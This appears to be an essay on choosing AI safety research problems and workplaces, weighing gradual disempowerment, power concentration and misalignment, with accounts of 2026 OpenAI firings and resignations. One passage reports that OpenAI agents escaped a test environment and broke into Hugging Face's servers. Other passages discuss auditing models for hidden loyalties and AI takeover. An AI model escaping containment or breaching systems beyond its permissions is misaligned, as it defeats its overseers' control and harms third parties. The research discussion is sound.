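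Logarithmic returns are the hardest assumption to check. The first people in a field may take the easiest projects, in which case joining early is valuable, or they may achieve little because they have no data, methods or colleagues. The example therefore shows that a large gap in headcount can narrowly outweigh a tenfold difference in risk, not that institutional risk is the better choice. A researcher's own skills can easily change the answer.

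### Critch's ranking of research fields

Andrew Critch, who later wrote the taxonomy of societal-scale risks with Stuart Russell, made an early attempt at this kind of comparison. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields out of ten for how much they would help to prevent an existential catastrophe. Each field also got a score for how much it would teach a researcher who cared about that goal, and scores for neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030. Five of the ten show the pattern:

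| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

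Critch thought alignment research was not enough because it usually concerned one person and one AI system, whereas humanity's survival would depend on many people and many systems. Critch gave robustness research a low score because companies, which need it to sell products, would fund it anyway and mostly use it to deploy AI faster.

Accountability and social choice scored well because of how Critch expected regulation to develop. Governments find it hard to require something that companies can call impossible, and that excuse is harder to make once researchers have published a working method. Computer scientists, as well as lawyers and political scientists, could therefore contribute to work on institutions by anticipating what the public will demand over the next 10 to 30 years and showing in advance that it is feasible.

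Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and made them two years before ChatGPT, so they are poor guidance for 2026. But they show how quickly a change in neglect can alter a ranking. Multiplying helpfulness by neglect, which Critch did not do, puts interpretability second of the ten fields in 2020 and joint fifth on the forecast for 2030. Its helpfulness score stays the same, but it falls because more people are expected to be working on it by then.

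### Research on the gradual loss of influence

A researcher convinced by the argument for gradual disempowerment would want to know where AI is displacing people's decisions, how far this can go before people can't reverse it, and what slows it down. Moon and Boudreaux point out that existing tests of AI systems cover capabilities, safety and alignment, but not how the systems affect who makes decisions. They recommend adding "agency evaluations". For example, an evaluation in an office that awards disability benefits might record how often staff overturn the software's recommendation, and which applications it rejects before anyone sees them.

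Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military decisions and critical infrastructure. A minimum is easy to write into law, but officials could meet it by approving everything the software recommended. Researchers would need to study how people use their votes before they could say what minimum was worth having. Finding the point at which a loss becomes irreversible would take longer, because researchers would have to follow similar offices for years as they came to rely on AI to different degrees. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making.

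Some remedies are quicker to test. Researchers could repeat the trial in which causal inference specialists mostly followed an AI agent's choices, but ask half of the specialists to write down their own choice before seeing the agent's. If those specialists followed the agent much less often, organisations would have a simple safeguard.

Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measurements, along with AI delegates that represent people's interests while staying competitive with other systems. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, ranks such delegates among the best approaches. Greenblatt would also require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, so that many suppliers could compete to offer the version most loyal to its user. The companies could still charge for access, which makes the proposal easier for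 them to accept than giving the models away.

Greenblatt ranks tools that make people more productive when they work with AI much lower, because businesses already have strong incentives to build them. Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, disagreed in the comments. Laine thinks culture and chance drive the race to build AI that replaces people about as much as economic necessity does, so early work on other kinds of AI could change the direction of the race.

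Other commenters doubted that personal delegates would work. One imagined a person with a single older model facing a government with tens of thousands of newer ones, and expected the government's models to win the delegate over. Another argued that a delegate good enough to protect an unskilled worker from a corporation's lawyers would arrive only when AI could already replace that worker. Researchers could test part of this now by having people negotiate with help from AI advisers of unequal ability and measuring how much the side with the weaker adviser loses. Greenblatt spent only about an hour and a half on the proposals and worries more about misalignment, so they are only a starting point.

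### Research on concentrated power

Someone who expects a small group to seize control has reason to work on safeguards inside AI systems and on ways for outsiders to see how those systems are used. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* recommends research on law-following AI, trained to refuse unlawful orders, and on audits that look for secret loyalties. One team could train a model to secretly favour a particular person, and another could try to detect it. Researchers have already given models simple hidden objectives, but these are easy to detect, so the useful work is on harder cases.

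An audit achieves little if a company can refuse to admit the auditors or ignore what they find. 80,000 Hours therefore also recommends policy work on transparency, whistleblower protection, and contracts between governments and AI companies that prevent either side from gaining too much influence. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more governments have the computing power to run advanced AI.

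The problem is neglected, but the field does not yet have room for many more people. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on it at a handful of organisations, fewer of them full-time, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. It still advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because few approaches are ready for newcomers and clumsy work could make matters worse.

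### Research on damaged public debate

A researcher who worries mainly about public debate could run the persuasion experiments that are still missing, such as one in which voters are free to ignore a campaign's AI. Another option is to work on provenance tools, which record where a picture or recording came from. These tools could have helped to expose the imitation of Joe Biden's voice in New Hampshire, but they would do little about a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate with true but selective facts. The value of provenance work therefore depends partly on what the persuasion experiments find.

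In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want to use AI to improve debate as well as defend it. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people study a policy and discuss it at length before making recommendations. Assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members, partly because good discussion needs trained facilitators and a place to meet. AI could summarise thousands of contributions, translate between participants and flag abusive messages, and each extra person would add little to the cost. People would still form their own opinions and make the decisions.

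Much of the evidence that deliberation works comes from small, carefully run groups, and the benefits may not carry over to a discussion among 50,000 people. Summaries are a particular risk, because language models tend to leave out minority opinions, and whoever runs the system can influence which arguments everyone else sees. Researchers could ask people with minority views whether they recognise them in the summary, and compare their answers with those for a human facilitator's summary. Enríquez and colleagues also warn that models may flatter participants instead of challenging them. They want developers to judge these systems by whether discussion becomes better informed and more representative, not by how long people stay online.

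### The case for waiting

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that most work on slow problems can wait. An AI takeover or a coup might become obvious only when it was too late to stop, and the people or systems behind it would resist attempts to stop it. But if people lose influence over many years, they can watch it happen, learn which parts of the theory were right, and use much better AI to find solutions. They would also have a strong reason to fix the problem if they were all losing out.

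Waiting to do research can be the better choice even if the research would probably come too late. Suppose a year of research would achieve three times as much in 2031 as in 2026, because researchers would know more and have better tools. Waiting would then be better unless the chance of being too late by 2031 was more than two in three. The factor of three is only an illustration, but AI's recent progress in mathematics makes large gains in research productivity plausible.

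The main reply is that people may lose the means to respond before they see the need. Moon and Boudreaux note that, according to several theories, human decision-making could erode until people no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing to reclaim it. 80,000 Hours adds that strikes and uprisings would have little effect if AI did the economic and military work. The problem may also be hard to see as it develops, because lost training and a faster fall in labour's share of income would take years to show up clearly in economic data.

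Better advice from AI might not be enough either. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out to Davidson that political leaders regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power followed by their AI taking over. Davidson thinks concentrated power is more likely than the disempowerment of all humans. If power did become concentrated, the people best able to stop the process would be those who gained from it, so they might have no reason to.

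Davidson's argument for waiting is most convincing for large redesigns of government or the economy, which depend on facts that nobody has yet. It is much weaker for measurement, because a researcher in 2031 can't go back and test how well a court's staff worked without AI in 2026. It is also weaker for rights and safeguards that people would have to bargain for, since workers have more bargaining power while employers still need them. Someone persuaded by the argument could therefore record how institutions work today, help preserve human skills, and otherwise spend the next few years studying misalignment or coups.

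### Work that helps on several views

A researcher who is unsure which danger is greatest can look for projects that reduce more than one. Audits are a good candidate, because methods for finding loyalties someone has hidden in a model may also find a misaligned model's hidden goals. Records of how often people override AI would be useful both to people who fear a gradual loss of human influence and to critics who think that fear is exaggerated.

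Verification is another candidate for a research agenda. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that researchers who concentrate on superintelligence may neglect the military systems that companies are building now. Arms control has often depended on physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a prohibited missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. Nobody has an equivalent test for an AI system, and Fujimoto and Benz judge that interpretability research is not yet reliable enough to supply one.

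Such a test could help governments check each other's AI without revealing secrets. Davidson's strongest case for gradual disempowerment includes governments that can't make a deal because neither can check the other's AI. If they could, they might slow an arms race, and there would be less pressure to remove people from military decisions. The same methods might let a legislature check what its own government's systems had been trained to do.

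A project that is useful on several views of risk isn't always the best choice. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that misalignment is the main danger and a 30% chance that concentrated power is. A specialised alignment project that would achieve 1 unit only if misalignment were the main danger has an expected value of 0.5. An audit project that would achieve 0.7 units in either case has an expected value of 0.56, but one that would achieve 0.6 has an expected value of only 0.48. The audit project is therefore the better choice only if it would achieve more than about 0.63 units in either case.

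### Work that could backfire

Research on how AI could concentrate power can also help people seize it. A detailed plan for an AI-assisted coup would help anyone who wanted to attempt one, and 80,000 Hours warns that if everyone believes their rivals are trying to seize power, some may try to get there first. Government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to take over but easier for officials to do so. Persuasion research carries a similar risk, since the British experiments that measured AI's influence also showed how to make a small, cheap model more persuasive.

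Reducing one danger can increase another. If a single organisation developed all advanced AI, it would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, but its leaders would have exceptional power. Strong security at AI companies slows the spread of the technology, which concentrates power somewhat. 80,000 Hours still expects strong security to reduce concentration overall, because it makes tampering harder. Alignment work can also make AI more useful to an owner who wants to seize control.

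Researchers can reduce these risks through their choice of project and of what to publish. Audits and transparency rules are harder to misuse than detailed accounts of how an attack would work. In persuasion research, a team could publish the size of the effect it found but withhold the model that produced it. 80,000 Hours advises people to work on something else if they lack good judgement about such dangers and have no one with good judgement to give them feedback.

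## How views of risk bear on careers

A researcher who has chosen a problem still has to choose where to work on it. Someone looking for hidden goals in the newest AI models may need a job at the company that trains them. Someone testing whether court staff can still work without AI needs a court's permission, and would gain little from access to the newest models. The employer also affects what a researcher can publish and whose money they depend on.

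### What each workplace offers

| Workplace | Access to models and data | Freedom to publish | Influence on decisions | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Unreleased models, training records, users' conversations | The company can refuse | Direct, but mainly over its own products | Investors and customers |
| Universities | Public models, and company data by agreement | High | Slow, through evidence and teaching | Governments, students, foundations, sometimes AI companies |
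| Government institutes | Some unreleased models, and official records | Officials may have to approve | Advice to ministers and regulators | Taxpayers |
| Non-profits | Public models, and sometimes a company's own by invitation | High, unless an access agreement limits it | Depends on whether companies and officials listen | Often a few large foundations |
| Journalism | Interviews, leaks and public records | High, within the law | Public pressure | Readers, advertisers and donors |

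These conditions are typical, and a partnership can combine them. For example, the study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude needed Anthropic's data, but David Duvenaud, an academic, co-wrote it.

Outside auditors may see only part of what they need, even when a company invites them in. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to audit the incident. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter citing reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI "may have limited" the audit. A former METR researcher later wrote that METR had too little time and too narrow a scope even to establish the facts.

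Government researchers can publicly argue for a policy, at least in their own names. Fujimoto and Benz, who want AI researchers to help lead arms control, work at a US national laboratory and say their views are not its official position. They also note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. A government scientist today therefore has less direct control over AI than a weapons scientist had over nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

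Non-profits depend less on companies but may rely on very few donors. For work on gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours suggests universities, think tanks and non-profit research institutes. One of the four organisations it lists is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that Coefficient Giving is also its own largest funder. One funder's opinions could affect which problems get attention, which jobs exist and who advises people to apply for them, although this doesn't make the advice wrong.

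### Matching the workplace to the risk

Someone who fears misalignment has good reason to want access to the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Dangerous behaviour may appear in them months before release, and training records can show when it began. A company may also adopt a safeguard more readily when an employee proposes it than when it appears in a journal. The main objection to working at an AI company is that safety staff help it compete. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, called the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) "a very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that the faster companies race, the less likely anyone is to solve alignment in time.

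One researcher moved from METR to OpenAI in 2026 to study how far AI could speed up its own development, expecting the company's internal data to give a better answer. The researcher still advised most research engineers to choose METR over OpenAI or Anthropic. Critics replied that OpenAI would use the results to develop AI faster. One added that evaluators who hope to work for the companies they evaluate have a reason to write reports those companies will like. This incentive exists even if everyone involved is honest. A waiting period before such moves would reduce it, but would also make evaluation jobs less attractive.

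Someone who fears corporate power may doubt that joining a company helps at all. They would be working for an organisation they distrust, and if it paid them partly in shares, they would profit from its success. A university, regulator or newspaper might suit them better. But employees are often the only people who see wrongdoing, so the case for joining depends partly on whether they would speak up and whether anyone would protect them if they did. People who fear an overbearing state face the same choice about government institutes.

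Someone worried about a gradual loss of human influence may do better outside these workplaces. A court administrator or newspaper editor can measure what their own staff can still do without AI, whereas an outside researcher would first have to persuade the court or newspaper to allow it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third person dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

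According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct that broke its rules on handling information, but it did not describe the violations.

The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected, verbally, not in writing, to how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's stated reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email, but that OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting and had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and wrote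 that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a reasonable confidentiality rule and enforce it more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge whether that happened here, an outsider would need to see the rule, the messages and how OpenAI treated others who broke it. The dismissals show how quickly a company can end a researcher's access. Korbak described a security guard taking the badge and walking Korbak out of the building.

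The three also worried that their colleagues would become afraid to speak and that OpenAI would give outside auditors less access. Those effects would take longer to appear. The number of concerns staff raised before and after October would be better evidence of them than the firings.

In 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Such a promise might not have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether safety was involved.

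### People who resigned

Mrinank Sharma, who co-wrote the study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma described a world in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. Sharma also wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions, and had seen this both personally and within the company. This is first-hand evidence that concern about society contributed to the decision to leave. But Sharma was describing a general difficulty, and was proud of some of the work done at Anthropic, including on internal transparency.

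The evidence for why Tom Cunningham left OpenAI is less direct. METR's *Tom Cunningham* page confirms that he moved from OpenAI's economic research team to METR but does not explain why. The explanation comes from an internal message, reported by WIRED and summarised in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, in which Cunningham warned that the team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist. A company could expand its research and still discourage unwelcome findings, so a better test would compare the studies its economists proposed with those it published.

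Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on their readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage explained that the executives and board had already heard most of this advice, and that efforts to prepare the rest of the world, including through regulation of OpenAI, might be more effective from outside. Limits on publishing also contributed to the decision. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier criticised a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

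These cases show that some researchers change jobs partly because of what they believe about risk or about their freedom to publish. They can't show how many do, because people who stay and quietly change a company's plans seldom explain this publicly. The best-known count is rough. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Without figures for OpenAI's other teams, it is hard to tell how much of this attrition was specific to safety.

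### Whether concern changes what researchers do

Many researchers who worry about AI keep working on it. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and about 5.5% of all respondents said their job involved AI slightly or not at all. Even if all of the 5.5% were among the 9%, more than a third of those who thought the risks were greater had jobs that involved AI more than slightly. Some of them may work on making it safer. The survey recruited only people who had published AI papers, so it also misses those whose concern kept them out of the field.

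Older evidence comes from what researchers write in their papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss their work's possible effects on society. It replaced this statement with a checklist the following year. The statements show what authors write when required to, which may have little to do with what they choose to study. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19 and found that 15% connected the project to a need in society and 1% discussed its potential harms. But authors who don't mention harm in a paper may still worry about it.

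By McAleese's estimates, the number of people in AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. Concern about risk may have drawn people into the field, but the growth could also have a simpler explanation, that funders and companies created more jobs. None of this evidence comes from tracking the same people to see what topics or employers they chose after stating a worry.

A study could test whether views of risk affect careers by asking researchers about their worries, then tracking their publications and jobs for five years. It would need to record where they worked at the start, because employers can shape their staff's worries as well as attract people who already have them. Another study could test whether funding affects what researchers study. If a foundation scores grant applications for work on concentrated power, the study could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with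 those who narrowly missed one. If both groups published equally often on the subject afterwards, the money would have made little difference to what they studied.

### Whether the field is short of people

People who wrote memos for the February 2026 summit broadly agreed that talent is the "binding constraint" on AI safety. If so, extra money would achieve little until more suitable people were available to fund. The researcher who left METR for OpenAI gave some support to this view, saying that METR badly needed more staff.

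The claim that the field is short of people comes largely from those who run or advise organisations, and they see unfilled jobs more clearly than they see rejected applicants. If people are scarce, funded posts should stay empty for months, whereas if money is scarce, employers should be turning away candidates they would like to hire. Both can happen in the same field when it has plenty of beginners but few people who can lead a team. One survey respondent at the summit similarly called for more effort to recruit experienced people who could start organisations and bring others with them.

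The same respondent complained that most AI safety fellowships, which typically pay newcomers to do a few months of supervised research, act as internship programmes for AI companies, which the respondent thought was fine but not enough. Someone who fears misalignment might count this as a success, while someone who fears corporate power might see it as donors paying to train the companies' staff. Fellowships could inform this disagreement by publishing where their fellows work one and five years later, alongside the same data for applicants who narrowly missed a place.

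### Fit, reversibility and timing

Personal fit matters when choosing a workplace as well as a problem, so someone who is good at getting officials to talk might do best as a reporter. 80,000 Hours thinks that philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science, as well as machine learning, may be particularly relevant to work on gradual disempowerment.

Uncertainty about the risks is a reason to prefer choices that people can undo. Before joining a company, a researcher can ask what they would be free to publish and what they could say after leaving. They can also decide in advance what would make them quit. The researcher who joined OpenAI drafted a list of such conditions, and planned to leave or change teams if the group could not publish something meaningful within four to six months. They also considered letting a committee of friends judge whether the work was doing harm,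 but thought this would be difficult in practice. Writing the conditions down is useful because colleagues, pay and interesting work can make it hard for someone to notice that their standards are gradually changing.

Timing is harder to plan for. Respondents at the summit estimated when there would be an even chance that AI could do over 90% of jobs. Their median answer was 2033, but answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. Suppose a researcher can either start work now or train for four years and then be twice as productive. Suppose also that only work done before AI reaches that level counts. The table measures this work in years of output at the researcher's current productivity.

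| Date AI reaches that level | Start in 2026 | Train first |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 0 |
| 2033 | 7 | 6 |
| 2045 | 19 | 30 |

If the three dates were equally likely, training would yield an average of 12 years of output, compared with 9 for starting now, even though starting now is better in two of the three cases. But if training made the researcher only one and a half times as productive, both options would average 9. The table also omits any extra value of early work, such as measurements that nobody could make later.
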